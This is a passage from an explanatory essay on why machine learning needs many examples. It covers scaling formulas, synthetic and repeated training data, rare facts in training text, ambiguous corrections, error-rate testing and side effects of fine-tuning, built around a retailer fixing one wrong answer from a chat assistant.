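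In both collections, the better formula gives a smaller saving. Different constants could in principle change the nature of the result, though Patel writes that they would not. If α and β were both 0.1, the saving would be about a thousandfold, but none of these fits gives a saving close to that.

The brain is not large enough to achieve even the full saving. Patel estimates that a leading model has roughly 5 trillion weights. If each of the brain's 100 trillion connections counts as one weight, the brain is 20 times as large, and the original constants give a saving of about 4.5 times.

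### Whether people are on a different curve

Patel concludes from this that humans are "on a different scaling curve altogether". The arithmetic supports the narrower claim that making current models larger cannot close a gap of thousands. To reach the broader conclusion, Patel must also assume that the formula holds far outside the range of the data behind it and that the training method stays the same.

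The brain has about 500,000 connections for each word a person takes in by adulthood, by Patel's figures. The five most lopsided runs that Besiroglu and colleagues recovered had only a little over 2.5 weights per token. Those runs already had losses up to 70% higher than models with similar computation, and Besiroglu and colleagues left them out of their main fit because the formula described them badly. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) reports that Hoffmann's advice on balancing size and data is robust, but that advice does not cover networks so far out of balance.

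The errors measured in this region don't support increasing size alone. When Kim and colleagues used standard training on 200 million tokens, a network with 1.4 billion weights did worse than one with 600 million. Both had started to overfit, which means they learned accidental details of their training text at the expense of patterns that also hold elsewhere. So with this method, unlimited weights would not produce even the saving in the table.

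But changing the training method changed the result. Weight decay is a standard setting that keeps pulling the weights toward zero during training, which discourages overfitting. The best value was up to 30 times the usual one, and with it the loss kept falling as the networks grew. The exponent for size was 1.02, compared with the roughly 0.34 that Hoffmann and colleagues had found. The scaling curve therefore depends on the training method as well as the kind of network, and ordinary changes to the method can shift it.

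Kim and colleagues reduced the need for data further with ensembles. They trained several networks on the same text with different random starting points and data orders, and averaged their predictions. The best ensemble they trained, five networks of 1.4 billion weights each, did as well as their standard method would have done with 3.75 times as much data. Extrapolating from fitted curves, they estimate that an unlimited number of networks of unlimited size would raise this to 5.17 times. Each of the five networks was 140 times the size given by the 20-tokens-per-weight rule for that amount of text, so saving data this way took a very large amount of computation.

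Nobody has shown that this improvement multiplies the 8.5-fold saving from size. Even if it did, the total saving would be about 44-fold, while the gap by Patel's count of words is tens or hundreds of thousands-fold. So people are probably on a different curve from today's models, but we can't tell from the curve alone whether the reason is a different algorithm, a better prior or richer data.

### Cheap text and expensive computation

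Developers had little reason to look for ways to train on fewer examples while new text was almost free. *Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap* argues that training on more unique text was usually cheaper than extracting more from each example.

Part of the demand for data also comes from the cost of running a model after training. Twenty tokens per weight makes the best use of a training budget, but a company that will answer billions of requests wants a smaller network, because each answer then costs less. Kim and colleagues describe models trained on 2,000 tokens per weight. By the refitted formula, a network a third of the optimal size needs about six times as much data to reach the same loss, and a network smaller than about a seventh of the optimal size cannot reach it with any amount of data.

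The essay applies this to self-driving cars, whose network has to fit in the vehicle. Tesla's Hardware 4 computer has 16 gigabytes of memory, enough for about 32 billion weights at 4 bits each. Nobody knows whether the scaling formula applies to driving. If it does, a network of this size needs far more data than a larger one would, and a network below some size cannot become good enough with any amount of data.

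Kim and colleagues cite estimates that the supply of web text grows by 3% a year, while the computation developers use for pretraining grows fourfold. If model size and training data grow in step, four times the computation requires twice the data, so demand for text doubles each year. The growing gap between demand and supply makes it worthwhile to use extra computation to reduce the amount of text that training needs.

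### Getting more from the same text

The simplest way to reduce the need for new text is to train on the same text more than once. Muennighoff and colleagues found that training for up to four epochs, or full passes over the data, is almost as good as training on the same amount of fresh text, but that the benefit is falling rapidly by about 40 epochs (cited in Yang, Zhang and colleagues, *Synthetic bootstrapped pretraining*, 2025). When Yang, Zhang and colleagues tested repetition themselves, a model trained twice on 200 billion tokens performed almost identically to one trained once on 400 billion different tokens.

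So a developer can get almost the same quality with about a quarter of the text. But the computation stays the same, because the model still processes every repeated token. Kim and colleagues found that the loss eventually rose when they kept repeating a small body of text. Even with strong weight decay, their networks did best with 8 or 16 epochs.

Yang and colleagues tried to extract something that repetition misses. Ordinary pretraining treats each document separately, although many documents are about the same thing, such as a scientific paper and the code that implements it. Their method has three steps:

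1. Search the training text for pairs of similar documents.
2. Train a model to write one document of a pair when given the other.
3. Run this model over the original collection, and add the documents it writes to the training text.

The model that writes the new documents is trained on the same collection, so it does not bring in knowledge from a stronger model. It has to infer the original document's subject and write something else about it.

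The smaller of two main experiments started with 10 billion tokens of real text and a budget of 200 billion training tokens. A model with 3 billion weights that trained on the real text 20 times averaged 47.7% correct answers over six sets of questions. Replacing some of the repetition with 75 billion tokens of synthetic text raised this by 2.3 percentage points. That was 42% of the 5.5-point gain from using 20 times as much real text with no repetition. At five times the scale, synthetic text delivered 48% of the gain from more real text, but both gains were smaller (0.8 and 1.7 points). The comparison model at that scale also had only 482 billion unique tokens, less than ten times as many as the model that repeated its text.

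Those percentages describe accuracy and don't mean the method replaces 42% or 48% of the missing text. The budgets match only for the final training run, because searching for pairs, training the model that writes the documents and generating them took extra computation.

An automated check also found factual errors in 15.1% of the synthetic documents in the smaller experiment and 8.7% in the larger one, compared with 1.8% of real documents. One original post about coffee houses in San Diego complained of average baristas at Café Lestat, but a synthetic version called the café a stand-out and its baristas amazing. A model can still learn how people write about coffee from the synthetic version, but it would learn the wrong thing about Café Lestat.

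The number of examples needed can fall further when a model already has a good starting point. Kim and colleagues took a pretrained model with 3 billion weights and trained it further on mathematical text. An ensemble of eight such models, using 4 billion tokens, averaged 40.6% on three sets of mathematics problems, while the usual procedure reached 39.2% with 73 billion. Some of this gain came from better settings, as the standard ones had evidently been chosen for plentiful data. Smaller batches of examples raised the average from 30.6% to 34.5% before any repetition or ensemble.

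### Practice on patterns without meaning

If much of pretraining goes into learning general skills, such as tracking a pattern over a long stretch of text, a model might be able to learn those skills without real text. Lee, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Training Language Models via Neural Cellular Automata*, tested this idea with artificial data. A cellular automaton is a grid of cells that all change in steps, by the same rule. Their grid was 12 by 12, and each cell had one of ten possible values. A tiny network with random weights calculated each cell's next value from the cell and its eight neighbours.

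Every sequence came from a new random network, so the language model could not memorise one rule and had to infer the current one from the steps it had already seen. The researchers removed the most repetitive sequences, which they identified by how far a file-compression program could shrink them. After training the model on 164 million tokens of these sequences, they trained it on ordinary text, keeping all its weights except those tied to the vocabulary.

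They report that this preparation lowered perplexity by up to 6% in their main comparisons. (Perplexity is *e* raised to the power of the loss, or roughly the number of equally likely tokens the model is choosing between.) Prepared models also reached the unprepared model's final perplexity up to 1.6 times as fast. Preparation on the automata worked better than preparation on 1.6 billion tokens of natural text. Gains on reasoning tests were modest. For example, with 32 attempts at each problem, accuracy on a set of school mathematics questions rose from 36.6% to 37.9%.

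A later experiment casts serious doubt on this. In *Rethinking Pre-pretraining*, Stern, Rocktäschel and colleagues (2026) repeated one of the comparisons and at first found a similar advantage, 5.4% lower perplexity. They then reduced the size of the random numbers used as starting values for the model's token representations. This improved the unprepared model by 9.0%, and the advantage of the automata disappeared. They did not retune the amount of automaton data for the new setting, which put it at a slight disadvantage, but much of the original gain seems to have come from compensating for poor starting values.

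They also compared using computation to train on artificial data with using the same computation to train on real text. Artificial data never gave better predictions of natural text. Even with only 100 million tokens of real text available, repeating them worked better. When the artificial training was added on top of the normal computation budget, it helped with 50 million or 100 million tokens of real text, but not with 1 billion.

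The models' ability to predict the artificial sequences also began to decline as soon as training on real text started. Including 5% artificial data in every batch prevented this decline but brought no clear improvement on natural text. Stern and colleagues used models with fewer than 1 billion weights, while Lee and colleagues saw larger gains at 3 billion than at 1.6 billion on one collection of text, so it remains unclear whether artificial data helps large models.

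In the cases where artificial practice helped, models were trained on close to the amount of language a child hears, which is also the range of the BabyLM challenge. Some entrants tried to imitate how children learn by giving their models simple text before harder text. According to *Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap*, this brought little improvement. That is weak evidence against the idea that people learn efficiently because they encounter language in a helpful order, since arranging text by difficulty reproduces only a small part of what a parent does.

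### Practice inside a learned model of the world

Programs that learn by acting often have too little experience to learn from. A program can generate more by learning a world model, a network that predicts what will happen after each possible action, and practising inside it. People seem to do something similar when they imagine the result of a move before making it.

EfficientZero V2, which Wang and colleagues presented in 2024, uses its world model to compare actions before choosing one. It also relearns from old experience using its current, better model. *Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap* gives its results on Atari 100k, a test that allows a program about two hours of play on each of 26 video games. On a scale where a human player scores 1, EfficientZero V2 had an average score of 2.43 and a median of 1.29.

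A few games raise the average a lot. EfficientZero V2 beat the human score in 15 of the 26 games. In Asterix it scored 62,000 against the human's 8,500, but in Private Eye it scored only 100 against about 70,000. It did well in games where rewards come often and quick reactions help, and badly in those where the player must explore for a long time before finding anything and people can use what they know about doors, keys and clues. This fits the experiments of Dubey and colleagues, in which people played much more slowly without familiar cues.

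Dreamer 4, a 2025 system by Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap, learned a model of the game Minecraft from 2,500 hours of recorded play. It then practised entirely inside that model and became the first program to obtain diamonds without practising in the real game, a task that takes thousands of decisions in the right order. Earlier programs that learned from recordings had used 100 times as much data and done much worse, though 2,500 hours is still more than a year of full-time work. The system needed a record of the player's key presses for only 100 of those hours to learn most of what it could about the effects of actions.

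Whether this counts as learning from less depends on whether repeated and imagined examples count. Steven Byrnes, who writes about AI safety and the brain, argues that they do. His example is AlphaZero, a program that learned chess and similar games by playing 40 million games against itself. Even if 100 games were enough to learn the rules and the rest could take place "in its head", he would still regard the 40 million as important. People usually stop paying attention to their surroundings when they replay a memory, so replay takes time away from new experience. On this view, repeated text and imagined games help an engineer who is short of data, but they do little to explain why people need less.

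### A missing algorithm or more computation

Byrnes believes the brain uses a kind of learning that nobody has yet discovered for machines. He expects training a system with human-level general intelligence from scratch will one day take only "one consumer gaming GPU", the type of chip in a home computer. He bases this mainly on estimates of how much computation the brain does, but he also considers sample efficiency relevant.

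*Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap* argues that most of the gap comes from unfair comparisons, and that known methods can mostly close what remains, usually by using more computation per example. The essay estimates that training such a system would take more than a thousand times the computation that the best consumer chip could supply. It also argues that the brain's learning rule probably wouldn't improve on gradient descent, since evolution had to find a rule that works with slow and noisy cells, and computer chips do not have those limits.

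Both think language models lack a proper way to plan and learn inside a world model, and the essay's author accepts that some algorithmic ideas are still missing. But they disagree about whether a better algorithm could save data and computation at the same time.

The experiments above mostly favour the essay on this point. Ensembles, synthetic documents and imagined games all reduce the need for data by adding computation. The essay gives one detailed example of a method that reduced both, practice on cellular automata, but Stern and colleagues have removed much of the support for it. Still, the amount of computation known methods require doesn't rule out an undiscovered method that needs less.

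The essay is less convincing about the size of the effect. In pretraining, the reductions in data that researchers have measured are mostly less than tenfold, and the computation they require rises quickly. If priors, sensory experience and cheap text explain nearly all of the gap, a few such reductions could cover the rest. If they leave a factor of a hundred or more unexplained, computation alone looks like a poor way to close the gap, and Byrnes's explanation becomes more likely.

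Byrnes proposes a comparison that would avoid most of the arguments about priors. A general learning program would get the equivalent of 18 years of varied experience, with videos, books and virtual worlds, and then 30 hours of driving practice. He says no known algorithm would learn to drive as well as a person this way. If one could, he argues, someone would have done it already, because it would be much easier than what Waymo and Tesla do. The essay's author replies that such a program might be too large for a car's computer, and gives a 60% chance that a greatly enlarged EfficientZero V2 could match a human driver after about two years of varied driving experience. That is far less than the companies have used, but still hundreds of times Byrnes's 30 hours.

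## Why a few corrections do not settle a narrow error

The retailer wants to change one answer, a much narrower task than learning to drive, in a model that has already learned what laptops and refunds are. Twelve corrections may still not be enough, for three separate reasons: the fact is rare in the model's training data, the corrections fit several different rules, and a few successful tests are weak evidence of how often the error still happens.

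### Facts that training text rarely mentions

Customers' questions have a long tail, meaning that many kinds of question are each rare but together make up a large share of use. If 1,000 kinds of question each account for 0.05% of an assistant's chats, no single kind seems worth much attention, but together they are half of all chats. Training text has a long tail too. The web has a huge number of pages about 30-day returns, and perhaps a handful that give this retailer's limit for refurbished laptops.

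*From Data to Knowledge* (Christoph, Ploner and colleagues, 2025) measured how much the number of mentions matters. The researchers trained eight small language models, two sizes of each of four designs, on the same roughly 5 billion tokens of Wikipedia. They counted a sentence as one mention of a fact if it contained both the fact's subject and its object, such as "Boeing 747" and "Boeing Commercial Airplanes", under any of their usual names. This method misses facts spread over two sentences and includes some sentences that name both things without stating the fact. To test a model, they gave it one statement for each possible answer ("The capital of Uganda is ...") and took as its answer the one to which the model assigned the highest probability.

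| Mentions of the fact | Correct, models of 172–247 million weights | Correct, models of 355–432 million weights |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer than 1,024 | 26–29% | 29–33% |
| 1,024 or more | 79–89% | 81–88% |

On the rarer facts, the larger version of every design did better, by 2.4 to 3.7 percentage points. On the frequent ones, two designs improved with size and two got slightly worse. Christoph and colleagues also fitted a formula for the chance of a correct answer after *x* mentions:

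$$F(x) = 1 - \frac{0.88}{(1+x)^{\alpha}}$$

For the best model, α was 0.12, which gives an accuracy of 12% with no mentions (a lucky or informed guess), 34% with ten, 49% with 100 and 62% with 1,000. Each doubling of the mentions removes only about 8% of the remaining errors. The curve underestimates accuracy on frequent facts, 85% of which the same model got right, but it shows how slowly accuracy rises with repetition.

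Kandpal, Deng and colleagues had found the same pattern in a much larger model in *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge* (2022). For each trivia question, they counted the relevant training documents, meaning those that mention both the question's subject and its answer. BLOOM, a model with 176 billion weights, answered 25% of questions correctly when there were about ten relevant documents and over 55% when there were 10,000. To check that frequency was the cause, they deleted every relevant document for a sample of questions and retrained a smaller model. It did much worse on the questions that had lost many documents. They extrapolated that a model would need about 10^18 weights to match people on questions with fewer than 100 relevant documents.

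Nobody has built a model remotely that large, and rare facts are still a problem. Li (2026), in *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, tested 201 models on questions in seven tiers of obscurity. The best models correctly answered only about 22–28% of the hardest tier, and some of those answers were probably guesses. Among models with published sizes, ten times as many weights added about 16 percentage points to the overall score. Once Li had allowed for size, release date made no detectable difference, so almost three years of better training methods had not helped a model of a given size remember more rare facts. The paper is a preprint by one person at a company, but its data cover 100 models with known release dates, and the finding fits the older work.

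The evidence from Smith, Shock and colleagues (2026), in *Predictable Confabulations*, is more mixed. They asked 38 models for academic references on 24 topics, and 37 of the models tended to do better on topics with more published research. The largest, DeepSeek V4 Pro, scored 0.90 out of 1 on climate change and 0.43 on preventing school dropout in rural areas, a topic with 32 published works. That contrast exaggerates the effect for this model, though, because over all 24 topics its scores had almost no correlation with the amount of research. (Smith co-founded the service that checked the references. The other authors compared it with human judges and found that it never accepted an invented reference.)

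Llama 3.2 1B, a very small model, produced nine references on political science, and eight of them were the same well-known book with different years. The retailer's assistant may be doing something similar when it gives the return period that most shops have. Li cites earlier research that found that popular knowledge suppresses less popular knowledge.

### How many exposures a fact needs

Counts from real text can't fully separate frequency from difficulty, because well-known facts may also be easier to guess. Gaber, Dolev and colleagues (2026), in *Why Pretraining Fails to Share Cross-Lingual Knowledge*, avoided this problem by inventing 2,048 facts, such as that a company called Cultramive sells silver-plated bicycles. They generated many differently worded documents about each fact and mixed a set number of them into the pretraining text. Models trained on a single language scored around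 chance on multiple-choice questions about facts that appeared in no documents. Their accuracy rose roughly with the logarithm of the number of documents, so each extra document helped less than the one before.

In the two-language experiments, documents in one language helped models little with questions in the other. Each fact had 0, 20, 100 or 1,000 documents per language. When a model with 360 million weights learned from both English and Arabic, a document in the other language helped 0.9% as much as one in the language of the question. For a model with 7 billion weights, the figure was 5.9%. The result was no better when the second "language" was English with every token given a new number, so differences in grammar or culture cannot be the whole explanation.

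Still, how often a fact appears in the training text does not fully determine whether a model retains it. The model in *LMEnt* (2025) learned some facts that appeared only one to ten times and forgot some that appeared more than a thousand times.

Twelve corrections and 1,000 documents aren't directly comparable. Pretraining scatters the mentions of a fact among billions of other tokens, whereas fine-tuning on 12 corrections concentrates on one fact and can quickly change the answers to those 12 questions. Whether the model can then use the fact elsewhere depends partly on how varied the examples are. *Can a Language Model Learn Facts Continually in Its Weights?* (2026) reports training models of 4 and 8 billion weights on a single repeated statement of each fact. Their scores were 26 to 28 percentage points higher under lenient marking than under strict marking, because they often gave answers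 that were only roughly right, which isn't good enough for a return limit. Varied restatements worked better, especially on questions where the model had to apply a fact or combine it with another.

So the long tail mainly explains why the assistant made this error and why it probably makes many others like it. Even if the retailer corrects the assistant's answer about refurbished laptops, nobody will have checked its answers to hundreds of other rare questions.

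### Five rules that fit the same log

The second reason would apply even if the model learned perfectly from every example. Suppose that all 12 logged questions begin "How long do I have to return" and then name a refurbished laptop. The correct answer is always 14 days. Suppose also that the retailer allows 30 days for refurbished phones, as it does for new goods. At least five rules agree with the whole log, and three extra questions are enough to tell them apart:

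| Rule: the limit is 14 days for | New laptop, usual wording | Refurbished phone, usual wording | Refurbished laptop, other wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| refurbished laptops (correct) | 30 | 30 | 14 |
| all refurbished goods | 30 | 14 | 14 |
| all laptops | 14 | 30 | 14 |
| everything | 14 | 14 | 14 |
| any question that begins "How long do I have to return" | 14 | 14 | 30 |

No two rows are the same, so the right answers to these three questions eliminate every rule except the correct one. But the right answer is 30 days for two of the questions, the ones about new laptops and refurbished phones. The assistant already answered those correctly, and staff record only mistakes, so the error log will never contain them. If the retailer trains only on its log, every example pushes the assistant toward answering 14 days.

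There are many more than five possible rules. Suppose the 12 questions share *k* features. For example, they might all concern refurbished goods, concern laptops, use the same opening words, be in English and come from customers who bought online. A rule could require any combination of these features before it gives 14 days, so there are 2^*k* such rules, or 32 when *k* is 5. Even 12,000 questions with the same five features would rule out none of the 32. The earlier bound on the number of examples doesn't help, because it assumes the examples are drawn at random from the cases that matter.

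Five well-chosen examples would be enough, each keeping four of the features and changing the fifth. If the limit for a new laptop is 30 days, "refurbished" is necessary to the rule. If the answer to a question in French is still 14 days, the language is irrelevant. But someone has to notice the shared features first. The retailer will probably think of trying a new laptop, but it may not realise that all 12 complaints came from online customers.

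### Shortcuts and underspecification

Shortcut learning occurs when a learner settles on a rule that works on the usual tests but fails when conditions change. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) demonstrates it with a small network that learned to tell stars from moons. In the training pictures, stars always appeared at the top right or bottom left, and moons in the other two corners. The network could have used shape, position or the number of white pixels, since the moons were smaller. It used position, and when the researchers moved the objects, it did no better than guessing. The paper also describes networks that recognise cows on grass but not on a beach.

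A larger dataset doesn't necessarily remove a shortcut, such as recognising cows by the grass around them, because most photographs of cows have grass in them. Changing the learner's design can remove a shortcut. Geirhos and colleagues note that a convolutional network could not have relied on an object's position, because it treats every part of a picture alike. Animals take shortcuts too. In one experiment, rats seemed to find their way through a maze by the colour of its walls, but the experimenters discovered that they were smelling the paint.

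A training procedure is underspecified if it can produce many different models that do equally well on held-out data, which are examples the developer keeps out of training and uses for testing. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, looked for this in systems for image recognition, medical imaging, language processing and predictions from health records. They trained models that differed only in arbitrary choices, such as the random numbers used to start training. In every application they tried, the models had nearly equal scores on held-out data but behaved differently on stress tests, which are inputs designed to check a particular behaviour.

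So two of the retailer's fine-tuning runs on the same 12 corrections could both get all 12 right, while only one gives the right limit for a refurbished phone. Training on nine corrections and testing on the other three wouldn't reveal the difference, because the three have the same features as the nine. The retailer needs stress tests like the questions in the table, which each change one detail to check whether the answer changes when it should.

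### Being told the reason

A new employee who saw only the 12 corrections could also pick the wrong rule. But a manager would normally explain that the firm that refurbishes the laptops takes them back only within 14 days, and that phones come from a different firm. The employee can then tell which feature matters and work out the right answer for a new laptop, a refurbished phone or an unusual wording without seeing examples of them. The question-and-answer pairs in the log don't include the manager's explanation, so training on them can't teach it.

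*Task Ambiguity in Humans and Language Models* (Tamkin, Handa and colleagues, 2022) measured how much such an explanation helps. People saw two sentences, each labelled X or Y, and had to label a third. Both examples were consistent with two different rules. For instance, the label could depend on whether the sentence mentioned an animal or on whether it mentioned an outdoor place. When the instructions didn't name the feature that counted, people were correct about 50% of the time, no better than chance. When the instructions named it, people made no mistakes on five of the six tasks.

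For one hidden rule, whether the sentence contained a negation, people scored 100% even without the explanation, perhaps because a "not" stands out to a human reader. So a strong prior can replace an explanation if it happens to favour the right rule.

A language model can also receive an explanation as text. In *FLEx* (2026), annotators explained a model's errors in ordinary language, and adding a short summary of their explanations to the prompt improved the model's answers to other questions too.

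### How many clean tests it takes

The third reason concerns the retailer's ability to know whether a correction worked. Suppose that the assistant still gets a fraction *p* of questions about refurbished laptops wrong. If the test questions are independent, the chance of seeing no errors in *n* of them is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The highest error rate that is still reasonably consistent with a clean run is the one at which such a run would happen only 5% of the time:

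$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

Under the statistical rule of three, the 95% upper limit on the error rate after *n* trials without an error is about 3/*n*. For 12 trials, this gives 25%, while the exact limit is 22%. So 12 clean answers are consistent with an assistant that still misinforms one customer in five. Showing that the rate is below one in 100 takes about 300 clean trials, and below one in 10,000 takes about 30,000. If one error turns up, showing that the rate is below one in 10,000 takes about 47,000 trials.

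The trials also have to be relevant, so questions about delivery charges don't count. Repeating the 12 logged questions 2,500 times each would produce 30,000 answers, but they would show only how the assistant handles those 12 wordings. If customers ask 20 questions a day about refurbished laptops, the retailer will need more than four years to collect 30,000. By then the supplier will probably have replaced the model, and the retailer would have to start the count again.

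The retailer could have another language model write 30,000 test questions. That is quick and worth doing, but the limit would then apply only to the kind of questions that model writes, which may be tidier than what customers type. The retailer would also need to test locality, meaning that the fix has not caused errors about other products. To show that the rate of new errors is below one in 10,000 for each of ten neighbouring products, such as new laptops and refurbished phones, it would need another 300,000 clean answers.

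A shop may reasonably decide that 300 trials are enough, since a wrong return limit costs it little. The acceptable error rate is far lower for robotaxis passing stopped school buses, which they kept doing after a fix. Knowing how a fix works can also replace some trials. If the shop's programmers write a line of code that inserts "14 days", they can read the line to see what it does, but nobody can yet read a large network's weights that way.

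### When one example might be enough

There is a good argument that the first two reasons understate how much a capable pretrained model can learn from a few corrections. Such a model already has the concepts "refurbished", "laptop" and "return period", so a correction may only need to indicate the right combination. In the earlier formula, this means the correct rule starts with a high prior probability, so the model needs very few examples.

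Tamkin and colleagues found some support for this. They also showed people and models up to 20 labelled sentences, giving the right answer after each one. The best model, from OpenAI, worked out the hidden rule significantly better than the human participants, but fell well short of an ideal learner. Large size and training on human feedback were both necessary, and models with only one of them did poorly. Ordinary language models improved greatly at unfamiliar tasks of this kind after fine-tuning on a small number of ambiguous ones. These models were from 2022, and current ones are much more capable.

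One example is most likely to be enough when the concept is ordinary, the operator intends its most natural reading, and only a detail is new. If the shop starts closing at six instead of five, a single correction should be enough, because hardly anyone would think it applies only to questions with the same wording. It also helps if the model reads the correction in its prompt, as the models in that experiment did. The same correction may have a narrower effect if it is used to update the weights instead.

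The laptop rule doesn't meet these conditions very well. A model with a lot of information about shops would probably generalize the 12 corrections to a shorter limit for all refurbished goods, so a better prior would make it more likely to give the wrong answer about phones. The argument also fails for concepts that exist only inside one company, such as a stock category called "Grade B", because the model didn't learn them in pretraining. Reasoning for longer can't supply the missing fact either. In Li's tests, models that reasoned before answering did somewhat better on questions of medium difficulty, but not on the most obscure ones.

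Even if the assistant learned the right rule from one correction, the retailer would still need about 300 answers without an error to show that the assistant's error rate was below one in 100.

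## Fine-tuning a model on its corrections

Fine-tuning on the 12 corrections will almost certainly fix the 12 logged questions, because a large network can learn to reproduce almost any 12 answers. The effect on other questions is harder to predict. A fix that generalises well also tends to cause damage, for reasons that a short calculation makes clear.

### What one step does to other answers

Let ℓ(*x*) be the loss on a question *x*. One step of gradient descent on a correction *c* changes the weights by −η∇ℓ(*c*). If the step is small, the loss on any other question changes by about

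$$\Delta \ell(x) \approx -\eta\, \nabla \ell(x)\cdot\nabla \ell(c)$$

The dot product multiplies the two gradients weight by weight and adds up the results. If it is positive, the step that helps with *c* also lowers the loss on *x*, and if it is negative, the step raises that loss. The dot product is rarely exactly zero because the model uses the same weights for all questions.

The last layer of the network shows what determines the sign. By that point the network has turned the question into a list of numbers *h*, called its representation, and the last layer uses *h* to compute a score for each possible token. For the weights in this layer, the dot product splits into two factors:

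$$\nabla \ell(x)\cdot\nabla \ell(c) = \big[e(x)\cdot e(c)\big]\,\big[h(x)\cdot h(c)\big]$$

Here *e* lists the error in each token's predicted probability, which is the probability minus 1 for the right token and the probability itself for the others. The first factor is positive when both questions need the same change, such as more "14" and less "30", and negative when they need opposite changes. The second factor is large when the network represents the two questions alike. So the correction improves the answer to a reworded question about refurbished laptops and worsens the answer to a question about new laptops, because the network represents both as similar to the question the retailer corrected.

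Suppose "14" and "30" are the only possible answers, and the retailer trains only the last layer on one logged question until the probability of "14" rises from 5% to 95%. Before training, the assistant gave "14" a probability of 5% on the reworded question and 2% on the question about a new laptop. The table shows the probabilities after training. Similarity runs from 0, for representations with nothing in common, to 1, for identical ones.

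| Similarity to the logged question | "14" for a refurbished laptop, reworded (right) | "14" for a new laptop (wrong) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5% | 2% |
| 0.2 | 15% | 6% |
| 0.5 | 50% | 28% |
| 0.9 | 91% | 80% |

The retailer wants high similarity for rewordings and low similarity for new laptops, but the network formed its representations in pretraining. "How long do I have to return a new laptop?" differs from a logged question by one word, while "My reconditioned notebook arrived 20 days ago" shares almost none. A good model represents meaning as well as wording, so the notebook question may still be the closer of the two, but the retailer can't count on it. (Fine-tuning normally changes the earlier layers as well, and the representations with them, so the percentages are only an illustration.)

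### Twelve corrections, many passes

The damage can keep growing after the model answers every logged question correctly. Suppose the 12 logged questions are so alike that the network represents them almost identically, and the new-laptop question has a similarity of 0.5 to them, but the notebook question only 0.2.

After a few passes through the log, the probability of "14" is 95% on every logged question. It is only 15% on the notebook question, so the assistant has mostly memorised the wording of the logged questions. On the new-laptop question, the probability of "14" has risen from 2% to 28%. "30" is still more likely, but an assistant that samples tokens in proportion to their probabilities would now give more than a quarter of those customers the wrong answer.

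The loss on the log is still slightly above zero, so gradient descent keeps adjusting the model's weights in the same direction. By the time the probability of "14" reaches 99.9% on the logged questions, it is 74% on the new-laptop question and still only 27% on the notebook question. The assistant gets all 12 logged questions right both before and after this further training, so staff who rerun the log will see no difference.

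### Catastrophic forgetting

Catastrophic forgetting, which McCloskey and Cohen described in 1989, is the same kind of damage on a larger scale. They trained a small network to add one to a number, then trained it to add two, and it quickly lost the first set of sums. The second round of training contained nothing to preserve the earlier answers, just as the retailer's log contains nothing about new laptops.

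The effect is often milder in current language models. *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale* (Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues, 2025) used 12 public benchmarks to compare almost 30 models with their versions from before a stage of further training. It counted forgetting question by question, so that learning about one president would not offset forgetting another. Forgetting was mostly low to moderate, and larger models usually forgot less. It was minimal in the s1.1 and LIMO models, which were fine-tuned on small sets of worked reasoning.

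This is good news for anyone planning a small fine-tuning run, but it is weak evidence about damage close to a correction, because general benchmarks don't include questions about new laptops. The locality failure that Yao and colleagues measured in GPT-J came from correcting single facts, which is closer to the retailer's case.

Some apparent forgetting is also a change in how the model answers. Harmon and colleagues found high forgetting in the OpenCodeReasoner models, which had learned from a narrow set of programming data. But when the answer options were numbers, these models sometimes replied with a number instead of the letter the test required. *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models* (2026) makes a related distinction between fast suppression of a behaviour and slower drift in the network's representations. Suppressed knowledge may be easier to recover than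 lost knowledge, but the customer gets a wrong answer either way.

### How often updates break correct answers

A regression, or negative flip, is an answer that was right before an update and wrong after it. *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (Sheng and Lu, 2026) counted regressions in five updates of openly available models with 7 to 9 billion weights. On MMLU-Pro, a set of multiple-choice questions, 24.7% to 29.3% of previously right answers became wrong, depending on the update. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, 2.6% to 23.6% did. The update with the highest GSM8K regression rate, from Mistral v0.2 to v0.3, raised the overall GSM8K score by 12.7 percentage points.

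Some of these flips are only lucky guesses that didn't recur. Harmon and colleagues estimate the share of all questions for which this happens as

$$F_{\text{chance}} = \frac{(1-a)(1-b)}{k-1}$$

where *a* and *b* are the accuracies before and after the update, and *k* is the number of options. In the update from Qwen2.5 to Qwen3, 365 of 1,245 correct MMLU-Pro answers became wrong. With ten options per question, the formula attributes about 110 of the 365 to luck. That leaves about 255 regressions in an update that improved the overall score by 2.1 points.

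Such figures are comparable only if they use the same denominator. Sheng and Lu divide by the number of answers that were right before the update, which gives 29.3% for this update. *Positive-Congruent Training* (2020), which defined the rate for image classifiers, divides by the total number of questions, which would give 12.2%.

A new version of a model involves far more training than 12 corrections, so these rates don't predict what the retailer would see, but they do show that a better average can hide many new errors. Sheng and Lu also looked for warning signs, such as low confidence in an answer, but no single sign worked well across tasks and updates. So the retailer has to keep a set of questions that the assistant already answers correctly and ask them again after every change.

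### Teaching a model a fact it lacks

The 14-day limit may be especially hard to teach because the model probably never learned it. *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* (Gekhman, Yona and colleagues, 2024) tested how fine-tuning on unfamiliar facts affects what a model already knows. (A hallucination is a false statement that a model makes up.) The study used PaLM 2-S, a Google model from 2023, and questions such as "Where is Benedict located?"

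To find out which facts the model didn't know, the researchers asked it each question with ten different sets of example questions. With each set, they collected the model's most likely answer and 16 randomly sampled ones. They counted a fact as unknown if none of these 170 answers was right. They then fine-tuned the model on training sets of equal size with different proportions of unknown facts, and tested it on other questions.

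The model learned unknown facts much more slowly than known ones. Its accuracy on a separate set of questions usually peaked after 5 to 10 passes through the training data. If training stopped then, the unknown facts did little harm because the model had not yet learned most of them. After 50 passes it had learned them all, and its other answers had become much worse.

| Facts used for fine-tuning | All test questions, early stop | All test questions, 50 passes | Questions it reliably got right before, early stop | Questions it reliably got right before, 50 passes |
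|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sometimes its first choice before | 43.6% | 43.2% | 98.4% | 97.5% |
| Never right before | 37.5% | 25.8% | 95.6% | 55.8% |

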